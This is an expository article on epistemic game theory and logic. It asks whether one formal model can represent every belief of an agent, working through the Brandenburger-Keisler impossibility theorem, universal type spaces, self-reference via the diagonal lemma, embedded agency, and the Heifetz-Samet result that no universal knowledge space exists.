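# Can one formal framework represent every belief of an advanced AI agent, including beliefs about itself?

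## What it means to represent every belief

Game theorists, logicians and computer scientists use formal models to describe what an agent, such as a person, a firm or an AI system, takes to be true. If the agent faces only a passive world, the modeller lists the ways the world could be and marks those the agent has not ruled out, or attaches a probability to each. If there are other agents, the model must also represent beliefs about beliefs. The agent's best action depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they believe, including what they believe about the agent. The agent therefore has beliefs about the others' beliefs, some of which are about the agent itself. Whether one model can represent all such beliefs has been an open question in game theory since at least the 1970s, and the answer depends on what "all" means.

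### A coin, two agents, four states

Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and Ann and Bob each have an opinion about which side is up. A belief model gives each of them a set of states, where a state is one way the agent's mind could be. Two states each are enough to start.

| State | Belief about the coin | States of the other agent considered possible |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | Ann believes heads | b1 only |
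| a2 | Ann believes tails | b1 and b2 |
| b1 | Bob believes heads | a1 and a2 |
| b2 | Bob believes tails | a2 only |

The last column is the possibility relation. In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Brandenburger and Keisler place only two conditions on it. An agent in any state must consider at least one of the other agent's states possible, and each agent must have at least one state in which it rules out at least one of the other's states.

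Their definitions of believing and assuming differ by one condition. Ann believes a set of Bob's states if the set contains every state she considers possible. She assumes the set if it contains those states and no others. In a1 she believes {b1}, and she also believes {b1, b2}, since anyone sure that Bob believes heads is sure that he believes heads or tails. But she assumes only {b1}. An agent has exactly one assumption in each state, and it is the agent's strongest belief, which implies all the others. An assumption can be false. For example, if Ann is in a1 while Bob is in b2, each has ruled out the state the other is in.

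These four rows describe infinitely many beliefs. In a1, Ann believes that the coin shows heads and that Bob believes this too. Bob in b1 considers both of her states possible, so she also believes that he is unsure what she thinks about the coin. This sequence continues forever, and the whole of it is her belief hierarchy. A type is a complete description of one agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about the other agents' types, so each state here is a type. In a model of a game, a state also records what the player does. In Brandenburger and Keisler's example of Matching Pennies, each player has two moves and two types, which make four states, and only the type determines what the player believes.

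Probabilities can replace the plain "possible". In the hierarchy that Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) build in *Epistemic Game Theory*, Ann's first-order belief is a probability distribution over the basic facts, and her second-order belief is a joint distribution over the basic facts and Bob's first-order beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose H or T and both want to match. Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to choose H or T, and equally likely to expect H or T from her. These probabilities don't determine whether she thinks he is rational. She may think he will choose whatever he expects of her, which would be rational, or the opposite, which would not, and only the joint probabilities distinguish these cases.

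A model may represent a player's beliefs about others in detail and still contain none of her beliefs about herself. Dekel and Siniscalchi leave out a player's beliefs about her own beliefs because they want a model to contain only beliefs that an observer could in principle elicit through bets, and a player's bets on her own conduct are hard to interpret. Brandenburger and Keisler's basic model also omits beliefs about one's own beliefs, although one could add a relation to represent them.

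### Three readings of "every belief"

On one reading, a model represents every belief if it is complete for a language, the collection of statements that an agent in the model can think about. Each statement picks out the set of states in which it is true. A model is complete for a language if, for every statement about one agent that is true in some state, the other agent has a state in which it assumes that statement. The coin model is complete for a very simple language containing only "Bob believes heads", "Ann believes tails" and a trivial statement that is true everywhere. Ann assumes the first in a1, Bob assumes the second in b2, and they assume the trivial one in a2 and b1. The model is no longer complete if the language also includes the word "not". "Bob does not believe heads" is true only in b2, and Ann has no state in which she assumes {b2}. Brandenburger and Keisler call such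 a gap a hole. The missing belief here is an ordinary one, that Bob believes tails.

Another reading compares models with one another. Suppose a second model gives Bob a further state, b3, in which he has no opinion about the coin. One can try to map this model into the first by sending each state to a state with the same basic facts, in such a way that the states an agent considers possible go exactly to the states considered possible after the move. Roy and Pacuit, in *Of what one cannot speak, must one pass over in silence?*, state this condition for models of knowledge and belief. Here the attempt fails because b3 has nowhere to go. A universal model is one into which every other model of its kind can be mapped. (Brandenburger and Keisler use "terminal" for nearly the same thing, and keep "universal" for models that one builds up level by level from hierarchies.)

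Roy and Pacuit also give a reason to want such a model. In the coin model, Ann and Bob each take for granted that the other has an opinion about the coin. The modeller may not have meant to assume this, but it follows from the choice of states. Adding states removes the assumption but may leave others. If no universal model exists, the modeller can never be sure of having removed them all.

A complete model is not necessarily universal, because completeness can be checked inside a single model, whereas universality is a claim about all the others. De Vito (2023), in *Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)*, works out part of the relation between the two for agents with conditional probabilities, extending a 2010 result by Amanda Friedenberg. A complete model contains every belief hierarchy if its sets of types are compact and its belief maps are continuous, which means,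 roughly, that no limiting types are missing and that similar types have similar beliefs. Under a weaker technical condition, the theorem guarantees only that the model contains every finite stretch of a hierarchy. A complete model needs infinitely many types once there are two or more basic possibilities, because there are already infinitely many ways to divide probability between them.

The remaining reading concerns self-reference, specifically whether every sentence about an agent's own beliefs, including "Ann does not believe this sentence", can receive a belief value (believed, not believed, or a probability) without contradiction. This question can't arise in the coin model, because Ann's states contain beliefs about the coin and about Bob but none about herself.

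A positive result on one reading of "represent every belief" may not help with another. Work on probabilistic types and on models of knowledge mostly concerns universality, Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem concerns completeness, and the logicians' results on belief concern self-reference.

### Counting the beliefs

The strongest requirement would be that Ann can assume any nonempty set of Bob's states, and Bob any nonempty set of hers. Counting rules this out. Bob's two states have three nonempty subsets: {b1}, {b2} and {b1, b2}. Ann has two states and makes one assumption in each, so she misses at least one subset. If we add a third state, a3, in which she assumes {b2}, she covers all three. But Ann's three states have 2³ − 1 = 7 nonempty subsets, and Bob can cover only two of them. If Bob has seven states, Ann must cover 127 subsets. If Ann has 127 states, the number of subsets Bob must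 cover has 39 digits.

Allowing infinitely many states doesn't solve the problem either. Georg Cantor proved that any set, finite or infinite, has more subsets than members. Adam Brandenburger used this in 2003 to show that no belief model is complete for a language in which every set of states corresponds to a statement, and Brandenburger and Keisler repeat the proof. One agent, say Ann, has no more states than the other, Bob. Bob's nonempty subsets outnumber his states, so they also outnumber Ann's states, and at least one of those subsets matches none of her beliefs.

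Cantor's method also finds a missing set. In the original coin model, pair a1 with b2 and a2 with b1, and collect those of Bob's states that Ann rules out in the state paired with them. In a1 she rules out b2; in a2 she does not rule out b1. The collection is {b2}, the hole found above. Ann cannot assume it in any state, because in each of her states it disagrees with her actual assumption about the partner of that very state. (The opposite pairing yields the empty set, which nobody can assume anyway. The proof therefore needs Bob to have more than one state.)

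This argument depends on two conditions. First, both agents must be able to hold every assumption about the other. Brandenburger and Keisler show that this is easy to arrange for Ann alone, by giving her one type for each nonempty set of Bob's states. Second, the language must have a statement for every set. A language with a finite alphabet has only as many statements as there are whole numbers, far fewer than the subsets of an infinite set of states. If such a language cannot express who considers what possible, Brandenburger and Keisler show that a complete model is easy to build, by giving each agent infinitely many states and assigning the expressible sets to them as assumptions. This method breaks down when the language includes statements about belief, because each assumption the modeller assigns may change which states satisfy the other statements. Counting cannot determine whether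 some other assignment would work, but Brandenburger and Keisler's main theorem shows that none does for the full first-order language of such a model.

Tohmé interprets the gap psychologically in *On the relationship between awareness and completeness in possibility models*. He proves that a possibility model is incomplete exactly when an agent is unaware of some nonempty event.

### Sets of states and sentences

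So far the objects of belief have been sets of states. "Ann believes that" is then an operator, a rule that turns one set of states into another. In the coin model it turns {b1} into {a1}, because a1 is the only state in which Ann believes that Bob believes heads. It turns {b1, b2} into {a1, a2}, and {b2} into the empty set. This means that two sentences that are true in the same states express the same belief. That is convenient, but it also means that Ann believes every mathematical theorem, however hard the proof, because a theorem is true in every state.

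The alternative treats "believes" as a predicate that applies to a named sentence, much as "is red" applies to an apple. Nicolai and Stern, in *A Guide to the Unified Approach to Truth, Modality, and Paradox*, motivate this with the sentence "Everything Mary believes is true". Logicians usually treat truth as a predicate and belief as an operator, which makes it unclear what "everything" ranges over. If both are predicates, it ranges over sentences. Logicians usually name sentences by giving each one a code number, using a method of Kurt Gödel's, so that statements of arithmetic can also serve as statements about sentences.

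Once sentences have names, some of them are about themselves. Informally, putting the phrase "is untrue when it follows its own quotation" after its own quotation produces a sentence that denies its own truth without using the words "this sentence". The diagonal lemma is the exact version of this construction. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* proves the lemma for any property E(x) that the language can express of the sentence with code number x.

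1. Let D be the operation that takes the code number of a formula with a blank in it, fills the blank with that same number, and returns the code number of the resulting sentence.
2. Let G(x) be the formula "D(x) has property E".
3. Fill the blank in G with G's own code number, and call the resulting sentence C.

C amounts to the claim that D(code of G) has property E. Filling G with its own code gives C, so D(code of G) is the code number of C. The theory therefore proves that C is true if and only if C has property E.

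Suppose a sentence C says of itself that it is not true. If C is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true. Alfred Tarski concluded that a consistent theory that can form such self-referential sentences has no predicate that expresses truth for all its own sentences. Now suppose C says instead that an agent, Ann, does not believe it. If Ann believes C, then C is false and she is mistaken. If she doesn't, C is true and she has missed a truth. Neither case is contradictory. A contradiction needs further principles, for instance that Ann draws the obvious conclusions and has correct beliefs about what she believes. Working out which principles an agent can keep requires care. For example, Löb's theorem limits how far an agent that believes only what it can prove may trust its own proofs.

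The diagonal lemma and Cantor's argument are closely related. Following the mathematician F. William Lawvere, Yanofsky derives both from a square table that records how each item on one list applies to each item on another. Both proofs apply the same change to every entry on the table's diagonal. If the change always alters an entry, as swapping yes and no does, the changed diagonal matches no row, so the table is missing at least one possible row. If the table does contain the changed diagonal, the change must leave some entry as it was. In the diagonal lemma, that entry is the self-referential sentence.

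In *Variations on a Montagovian theme*, Schwarz roughly recommends that we avoid using sentences as objects of belief. On this view, the formal limits come from sentence-like objects of belief, have little to do with the choice between operator and predicate, and disappear if beliefs are about sets of possible worlds. This seems right for the liar and its relatives, but it does not block Cantor's argument, which is about sets. Nicolai and Stern also point out that liar-like paradoxes return without any named sentences once the language can generalise over whatever an agent believes, and they count the Ann-and-Bob paradox among these.

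### An agent inside the world it models

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments, is like Alexei. AIXI is uncomputable, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains it. Emmy lives inside her environment. She is smaller than it, made of the same stuff, and able to reason about and change herself. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent embedded.

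Emmy faces all three questions at once. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of possible worlds, or hypotheses, and discards those the evidence refutes, so she wants her set to leave nothing out. But she has no room for a detailed copy of the true world. *Embedded World-Models*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper by the same two researchers, describes the consequences. Her total prediction loss is still guaranteed to be no more than a fixed amount above that of any hypothesis in her set, and that amount depends only on the weight she first gave the hypothesis. But her beliefs may oscillate forever, and her probabilities may not match the frequencies of events.

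Emmy's world also contains other agents that form beliefs about her. If two players of rock-paper-scissors both try to win and can predict each other better than chance, each correct prediction gives the predicted player a reason to choose a different move. In such games, the assumption that the truth is among an agent's hypotheses may be inconsistent, not just unrealistic. MIRI illustrates the further problem of self-reference with a map of the final route of a road still under construction, whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

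The argument from size is the weakest of these. A detailed replica of the world won't fit into a part of it, but a short description can specify something very large, and Yanofsky's survey includes the proof that a program can print its own complete description. MIRI likewise allows that an agent might know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. More memory and faster computation would let the agent work out more, but they wouldn't help the mapmaker, who could know everything about the builders and still have no correct map to draw.

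## Probabilities about other agents' probabilities: the universal type space

Belief hierarchies are infinite, and game theorists found them very hard to work with. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, Harsanyi (1967) replaced each player's hierarchy with a single object, the player's type. A type specifies the player's preferences and the probabilities she assigns to the state of the world and to the other players' types. She knows her own type but usually not theirs.

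This definition is circular, since Ann's types consist of probabilities about Bob's types and his consist of probabilities about hers. In a small model the circle is harmless. Take the coin under the cup again, but let Bob's two types now have credences, b1 giving heads 0.9 and b2 giving it 0.4. One of Ann's types has these probabilities:

| | Bob is b1 | Bob is b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.2 |
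| Tails | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Ann's credence in heads is the sum of the first row, 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Her credence that Bob is b1 is the sum of the first column, 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Her expected value for Bob's credence in heads is the average of his two possible credences, weighted by her probabilities for his types: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70.

Ann's expectation of Bob's credence equals her own credence only because of the numbers in this example. If b2 gave heads a probability of only 0.2, Ann's own credence would still be 0.7, but her expectation of Bob's would be 0.62. The theory allows agents to expect others to disagree with them.

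The table also determines what Ann would think if she learned Bob's type. Her credence in heads would rise to 0.5/0.6, about 0.83, if he were b1, and fall to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 if he were b2. So she thinks his opinion is informative but a little too extreme. If the table had the same row and column sums but no correlation (0.42 and 0.28 in the top row, 0.18 and 0.12 in the bottom row), her credence would stay at 0.7 whichever type he was.

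To go one level further, we need Bob's probabilities for Ann's types. If this is the only type she has, b1 and b2 must both give it probability 1. Bob is then certain that Ann's credence is 0.7, Ann is certain that he is certain, and so on. Roy and Pacuit want a universal model to remove unintended assumptions like these. Heifetz and Samet (1998) point out in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* that without such a model, the phrase "all possible types" would have no definite meaning.

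### Building the hierarchy level by level

Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that a largest type space exists. They went back to the explicit sequence of beliefs and built it up from the basic facts:

1. Level 0 contains the possible states of the world, here heads and tails.
2. Level 1 adds a probability distribution over level 0 for each player. A level-1 description might read "heads, Ann at 0.7, Bob at 0.9".
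3. Level 2 adds a probability distribution over the level-1 descriptions for each player. In the example, Ann gives 0.5 to "heads, Ann at 0.7, Bob at 0.9", 0.2 to "heads, Ann at 0.7, Bob at 0.4", and so on through the table.
4. Each later level adds a distribution over the descriptions at the level below.

The distributions have to satisfy two conditions. The first, called coherence, is that a player's beliefs at consecutive levels must agree about everything they both cover. Ann's level-2 belief gives heads a total probability of 0.7, so her level-1 belief must also give heads 0.7. The second is that each player is certain of her own lower-level beliefs, so every description to which Ann gives positive probability includes "Ann at 0.7".

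Mertens and Zamir prove that one can always extend a coherent description by another level. Repeating this forever yields a state of the world together with an infinite belief hierarchy for each player.

It is less obvious that a hierarchy is a type in Harsanyi's sense. Ann has a separate distribution at each level, whereas a type has a single distribution over the world and Bob's types. In *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*, Brandenburger and Dekel (1993) gave a simpler construction than Mertens and Zamir's and proved this step using a theorem of Andrei Kolmogorov's. Suppose you have probabilities for the first toss of a coin, the first two tosses, the first three and so on, and they all agree with one another. By Kolmogorov's theorem, exactly one distribution over infinite sequences of tosses fits them all, so they also determine the probability that heads comes up infinitely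 often. In the same way, Ann's coherent beliefs at the finite levels determine exactly one distribution over the world and Bob's infinite hierarchies.

Her own coherence is not quite enough, as Dekel and Siniscalchi explain in their account of this construction. Ann's hierarchy may be coherent and still give positive probability to an incoherent hierarchy of Bob's, for example one with a first-order credence of 0.9 in heads and a second-order belief that implies 0.6. Brandenburger and Dekel therefore keep only the coherent hierarchies in which Ann is certain that Bob's is coherent, then only those in which she is also certain that he is certain that hers is, and so on. Call the set that survives every stage T. For two players with the same set S of basic facts, the result is

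T = Δ(S × T),

where Δ(S × T) is the set of all probability distributions over pairs of a state of the world and a type of the other player. The equals sign means that the two sides correspond one to one. Each type determines one such distribution, and each such distribution belongs to one type.

This space meets two of the standards for representing every belief. It is complete in the sense appropriate to probabilities, because Ann has a type for every distribution over the world and Bob's types. Mertens and Zamir show that it is also universal, meaning that it contains a copy of every type space of their kind that has no duplicates, with all beliefs preserved. The space is infinite even for a single coin, but finite type spaces can approximate any self-contained part of it as closely as one likes, which helps to justify the small models that most applied work uses.

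The finite levels of a probabilistic hierarchy also determine all the levels above them. *Hierarchies of knowledge* (Heifetz and Samet, 1999) shows that this need not hold in models of knowledge.

### Why Cantor's argument does not apply

Cantor's argument seems to rule out the equation T = Δ(S × T). Ann and Bob each need a type for every possible belief about the other's types, and this requirement proved impossible to meet when a belief could be any set of states.

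But there are fewer distributions than sets. Suppose the points between 0 and 1 stand for Bob's types. A probability distribution is countably additive if the probability that one of countably many mutually exclusive events occurs is always the sum of their probabilities. Such a distribution over the interval is determined by the probability it gives to the stretch from 0 to q, for each fraction q. The fractions are countable, so the distribution amounts to an infinite list of real numbers. There are as many such lists as there are real numbers, which is also the number of points in the interval. The interval therefore has no more distributions than points, although it has more subsets than points. The same holds for every standard uncountable space, including the type space of the coin. Without countable additivity, the list would not determine the distribution, and there would again be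 more distributions than points.

If each of Ann's types is paired with one of Bob's, Cantor's method still produces a set, made up of those of Bob's types to which Ann's paired type gives probability zero. None of Ann's types gives positive probability to exactly the members of this set, but she is not missing a belief, because no distribution could do so. The set is uncountable, and a distribution can give positive probability to only countably many individual types. Ann has, however, lost the general ability to consider possible exactly the members of a given set, which made sense for every nonempty set in the original coin model.

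She also has no probabilities for some sets of Bob's types, because the theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets. These include every set one can build from intervals by taking complements and countable unions, but not every subset.

### Coherent beliefs that no type can have

Kolmogorov's theorem requires a well-behaved space. Mertens and Zamir assume that the set of basic facts is compact, and Brandenburger and Dekel assume that it is a complete, separable metric space, as the real line is. These assumptions are topological, meaning they concern which points lie close to each other, and it isn't obvious why a theory of belief should need them.

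Heifetz and Samet proved that a universal type space exists without topological assumptions. They describe each state of every type space by listing all the statements that are true in it. These statements are built from statements about the world using "not", "and", and "this player gives that statement a probability of at least p". The set of all descriptions that occur in any type space is itself a type space, and every other type space maps into it. Each description takes its probabilities from a type space in which it occurs, so the proof doesn't need Kolmogorov's theorem to construct them.

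In general, the collection does not contain every coherent hierarchy. *Coherent beliefs are not always types* (Heifetz and Samet, 1999) constructs a coherent hierarchy that belongs to no type in any type space. The construction starts from an example that Andersen and Jessen published in 1948, which uses a shrinking sequence of subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. No point belongs to all of the subsets, yet any measurable set that covers one of them has length 1. For every n, drawing a number at random from the nth set and writing it down n times gives a valid probability distribution over lists of length n, and the distributions for different n agree. But no distribution over infinite lists agrees with all of them, because it would require drawing a number that belongs to every set.

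Heifetz and Samet adjust these lists so that every entry comes from the same space, then convert them into beliefs. The first entry is the state of the world, the second is the state Ann is certain of, the third is the state Ann is certain that Bob is certain of, and so on. The distributions over finite lists then become Bob's beliefs at successive levels. Each level is a valid distribution and agrees with the one below, but no single distribution over the world and Ann's full hierarchies agrees with them all.

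One can recover the universal space by deleting hierarchies like this one in rounds. The first round removes hierarchies with no matching distribution, and each later round removes those whose distribution gives weight to hierarchies already removed. Infinitely many rounds may not be enough, so the process continues from whatever is left until a round removes nothing.

According to *Topology-Free Type Structures with Conditioning Events* (Guarino, 2022), Heifetz and Samet's method showed that their space was universal and free of duplicates, but not that it was complete, meaning that it had a type for every distribution over the other players' types. Martin Meier proved completeness in 2012 with a logic that allows infinitely long statements. Guarino uses category theory to obtain all three properties at once for agents who also have beliefs conditional on events they may observe.

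Two papers by Miklós Pintér are compatible with Heifetz and Samet's results, though they may appear not to be. *The non-existence of a universal topological type space* (2009) proves that no universal space exists if type spaces may have any topology and the maps between them must be continuous. Its counterexample uses a single agent whose type is a number between 0 and 1, with three different topologies, or rules for which numbers count as close. The three resulting spaces contain the same events and the same beliefs, and all of them map into Heifetz and Samet's space if the maps need not be continuous. The proof therefore doesn't identify any belief missing from the universal space. *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type* (2012, unpublished) doesn't contradict Heifetz and Samet, despite its title, because it defines hierarchies differently.

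For a coin, or any finite list of basic facts, the topological assumptions hold automatically, so every hierarchy that satisfies the coherence conditions is a type.

### Certainty about one's own type

Ann can be uncertain about the coin and about Bob, but never about her own type. Mertens and Zamir impose this directly by requiring each player to be certain of her own lower-level beliefs. Other constructions, such as Dekel and Siniscalchi's, leave out a player's beliefs about her own type. *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) also gives players no explicit beliefs about their own beliefs, in a model with a continuum of players, each too small to affect the whole. In all these cases the modeller settles an agent's beliefs about itself in advance, and the universality theorem adds nothing about them.

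The theorem could accommodate an agent that is unsure of its own type. Heifetz and Samet require agents to be certain of their own types, but remark that only a few lines of their paper would change without this condition. Ann might then give heads 0.7 while thinking it possible that her credence is really 0.6. Self-referential beliefs would still be excluded. The universal type space contains every belief that can be built up from basic facts about the world, but each statement in Heifetz and Samet's language is built from statements already available, so a sentence such as "Ann gives this very sentence a probability below one half" never appears.

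### Which types support which behaviour

Game theorists use types mostly to work out what players will do. A standard procedure deletes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about what the other player will do, then repeats this with beliefs limited to the remaining strategies until no more can be deleted. In finite games, the surviving strategies are exactly those that a player might choose if both players are rational and this is common belief, meaning that both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on.

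To prove this, we must find a type that supports each surviving strategy. For each one, we choose a belief about the other player's surviving strategies that makes it a best response. We then define a type that expects the other player to use those strategies, each paired with the type chosen for it. If there are infinitely many strategies, we must make these choices in a way that keeps Ann's probabilities about Bob's types defined. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble, 2025) shows that whether this is possible can depend on which axioms of set theory we assume.

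The usual axioms suffice to prove the equivalence if the payoffs are bounded limits of continuous functions and the strategy spaces are locally compact, like the real line. For a much wider class of payoffs, Zoble's proof needs a determinacy axiom, which states that one player has a winning strategy in every infinite game of a certain kind. He also constructs a game in which a strategy survives every round of deletion although no type supports it, assuming the Continuum Hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers. If the equivalence held for all games with bounded payoffs, every set of real numbers would be measurable, which contradicts the axiom of choice. Zoble proves that assuming the equivalence for all such games is consistent if and only if it is consistent to assume an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large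 that the usual axioms can't prove it exists.

These results don't reveal a gap in the universal type space. In the game that Zoble constructs, the supporting hierarchy is absent because no such hierarchy exists. But they do show that having every type is not the same as knowing which types there are. (The games in question have infinitely many strategies and, in the problem cases, very irregular payoffs.)

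Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Strategic Type Spaces*, address a more practical difficulty, the enormous size of the universal space. With two states of the world, a first-order belief is a number between 0 and 1, a second-order belief is a distribution that involves all such numbers, and each further level is more complicated. A model that has to serve for every game needs some of this detail. Gossner and Veiel cite a 2007 theorem of Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris that two types have the same actions left after repeated deletion in every game only if their belief hierarchies are identical. But for a particular game, most of the distinctions between hierarchies are irrelevant.

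They therefore fix a finite game and describe each type by the actions it allows. The first entry in the description lists all the player's actions. The second lists the best responses to what the type believes about the world when opponents may do anything, and each later entry lists the best responses when opponents are limited to the actions in their previous entries. Suppose Ann and Bob each bet on the coin at even odds. There are then only three descriptions, one each for types that bet on heads, bet on tails or are indifferent. Ann's type from the table, with its credence of 0.7 in heads, has the same description as every other type whose credence in heads is above one half, whatever that type believes about Bob.

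In games where the players' actions affect one another, there may be infinitely many descriptions, but they are always countable. Successive entries in a description can only lose actions, so the entries for a player with five actions change at most four times, though any number of rounds may pass between changes. Gossner and Veiel prove that, for each player, a finite automaton (a device with finitely many internal states) generates all the descriptions. They also prove that this is the smallest space that preserves the sequence of best responses and still assigns a description to every belief about the world and the opponents' descriptions. The space is smaller because it merges some beliefs that differ. For example, two of Ann's types with credences of 0.6 and 0.9 share a description in the even-odds bet, so someone who later offered her a bet at three to one would have to start again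 with a new space.

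## Knowledge about knowledge: why no universal model exists

Game theorists and economists also model what agents know, without using probabilities. Their standard tool is a knowledge space, a set of states of the world that is divided into cells, separately for each agent. Each state settles the basic facts and what every agent knows. An agent cannot tell apart the states within a cell, and she knows a statement if it is true in every state of the cell she is in. Anything she knows is therefore true, and she always knows whether she knows a given statement.

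Suppose Ann has looked at the coin under the cup and Bob has not. A model with two states, heads and tails, can represent what each of them knows about the coin if Ann has a separate cell for each state and Bob has one cell containing both. But this model also implies that Bob knows Ann has looked. If beliefs were represented as probabilities, the modeller could avoid such unintended assumptions by using the universal type space. Heifetz and Samet (1998) proved in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* that no such universal space exists for knowledge, even with only two agents and one coin.

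### The rank of a knowledge space

A map between knowledge spaces preserves knowledge if it keeps the basic facts and sends each agent's cell exactly onto a cell of the same agent. This is the same condition that a map between belief models must meet.

To show that no knowledge space can receive such a map from every other, Heifetz and Samet measure how complicated the knowledge in a space can get. They sort its states into groups, level by level:

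1. Level 0 puts states together if they have the same basic facts, here heads or tails.
2. Level 1 splits these groups according to which agents know which side is up.
3. Each later level splits the groups again, according to what the agents know about the events of earlier levels. (An event of a level is any collection of whole groups.)

The finite levels may not finish sorting the states. Level ω comes next and combines all their distinctions, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. These levels are numbered by ordinals, which continue counting past the finite numbers and have no last member. In any particular space, the splitting stops at some level because there is a fixed number of states to separate. The rank of the space is the first level after which nothing changes. The two-state space above has rank 0, since the coin alone separates its states.

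The proof first shows that no knowledge-preserving map leads from a space to one of lower rank. Such a map matches the events of the two spaces level by level. Level 0 matches because the map preserves the basic facts. If all earlier levels match, the next one does too, because "Bob knows E" in the second space corresponds to "Bob knows the event that matches E" in the first. So once higher levels add no distinctions in the second space, they add none in the first. Heifetz and Samet then construct a knowledge space of every ordinal rank. No space is therefore universal, because some other space always has a higher rank and cannot map into it.

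### Sober and drunk records

Heifetz and Samet's construction gives each agent a record, a sequence of the letters S for "sober" and D for "drunk". A state of the world consists of the side the coin shows and the two records. Each agent knows her own record. If her first letter is S, she also knows which side the coin shows. If any later letter is S, she knows the letter one place earlier in the other agent's record.

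Records of length 1 give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. If Ann is sober, she knows the coin and is unsure only of Bob's letter, so she considers two states possible. If she is drunk, she considers four possible. Neither agent ever knows whether the other is sober. Level 0 divides the eight states by the coin, and level 1 separates them all by who knows the coin, so the rank is 1.

Records of length 2 give 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 states. Ann's record determines what she can tell apart:

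| Ann's record | What she knows besides her record | States she considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| SS | The coin and Bob's first letter | 2 |
| SD | The coin | 4 |
| DS | Bob's first letter | 4 |
| DD | Nothing | 8 |

With the record DS, Ann knows whether Bob knows which side of the coin is up, but she doesn't know which side it is. She never learns Bob's second letter, so she doesn't know whether he knows whether she knows which side is up. To find out, she needs a third letter in her own record. Records of length 3 give 128 states, and for every finite n, records of length n produce a space of rank n.

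The 32 states do not map into the 8 because Ann never knows in the smaller space whether Bob knows how the coin landed, so no state there can match the ones in which her second letter is S. The smaller space doesn't map into the larger one either, so a higher rank doesn't guarantee a map. In the 8-state space Ann knows that Bob doesn't know whether she is sober, but in the 32-state space she never knows this, because whether Bob knows depends on his second letter.

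A modeller who wants both can treat all 40 states as one space with two unconnected parts. Any set of knowledge spaces can be combined this way, and each maps into the combined space. But the combined space has a rank, and some space outside it has a higher rank.

### The first infinite level

Now let each record have a letter at every finite place 1, 2, 3 and so on, and one more at place ω. No place comes immediately before ω, so a letter there needs a different meaning. Heifetz and Samet require that each agent's letters at the finite places are all D (drunk) from some place onward. The agent's final lapse is the place where this unbroken run of Ds begins. An S at place ω means that the agent knows whether the other agent's final lapse is at an odd or an even place.

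No combination of letters at finite places gives an agent this knowledge. Suppose Ann's record starts with S and continues with Ds. She knows how the coin landed but nothing about Bob's letters at the finite places, so for all she knows, his final lapse could be at place 6 or place 7. Staying sober longer wouldn't help her. If her final lapse is at place 100, she knows at most Bob's first 98 letters, and he may have been sober again at any later place.

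Two states can differ only in Ann's letter at place ω. Every event of a finite level contains both of these states or neither, but Ann knows in only one of them whether Bob's final lapse is odd. A complete account of what both agents know at every finite level therefore leaves out something that Ann knows. Bob may be unsure whether she knows it, which a letter at place ω + 1 can settle. The records continue through all the ordinals, with a new parity to learn at each place that has no immediate predecessor.

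Heifetz and Samet must also prove that drunk agents lack this knowledge. If Ann is drunk at place 5, for example, she must consider possible a state in which Bob's fourth letter is different. But changing Bob's letters may change the parity of his final lapse, and if Ann is sober at ω, she knows that parity and can rule the new state out. Heifetz and Samet therefore add one more S to Bob's record, after both agents have lapsed, at a place that restores the parity. Ann is drunk at the next place, so she doesn't notice.

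The spaces are not especially large. The rule that everyone eventually lapses excludes the uncountably many records that would have a letter at every finite place, and it leaves an infinite space in this construction with only as many states as its records have places. A space that reaches level ω + 1 is therefore countable, and smaller than the universal type space of a coin. The difficulty comes from how the agents' knowledge is related, so allowing many more states would not remove it.

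Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi had already presented a space of rank ω + 1 with three agents in their 1991 paper *A model-theoretic analysis of knowledge*. Fagin proved in 1994, independently of Heifetz and Samet, that spaces of every rank exist, but his proof did not construct them.

### Why probability is different

The rank of a probabilistic type space never exceeds ω. Heifetz and Samet attribute this difference from knowledge spaces to continuity, a property of countably additive probabilities that knowledge lacks.

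Suppose Ann's beliefs about Bob's record imply that his final lapse is at place 1 with probability 1/2, at place 2 with probability 1/4, at place 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. These probabilities follow from her beliefs at the finite levels. For instance, the probability of a final lapse at place 4 is the limit, as n grows, of her probability that Bob is sober at place 3 and drunk from place 4 to place n. By countable additivity, the probability that the place is odd is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. Her beliefs at the finite levels therefore determine her belief about whether the place is odd or even.

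If she learned that the place is odd, her finite-level beliefs would also have to change, with her probability that Bob was drunk at each of the first ten places rising from about 1/2 to about 3/4. But in the knowledge space, the same discovery changes nothing at the finite levels, because every finite beginning of Bob's record can continue to a lapse at an odd place or at an even one.

Let Eₙ be the event that Bob's final lapse is at an odd place no later than n. These events grow with n, and their union is the event that the place is odd. Ann can know that the place is odd without knowing Eₙ for any n. A countably additive probability can't behave this way, because if Ann's probability for Eₙ is at most 0.9 for every n, her probability that the place is odd is also at most 0.9.

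Knowledge also differs from probability in not being additive. If we write 1 for the events an agent knows and 0 for all others, then Ann, before she looks at the coin, gives 0 to heads, 0 to tails and 1 to "heads or tails". Non-additivity does not explain the lack of a universal model, because Heifetz and Samet showed in 1996 that non-additive beliefs also have a universal space, provided they are continuous.

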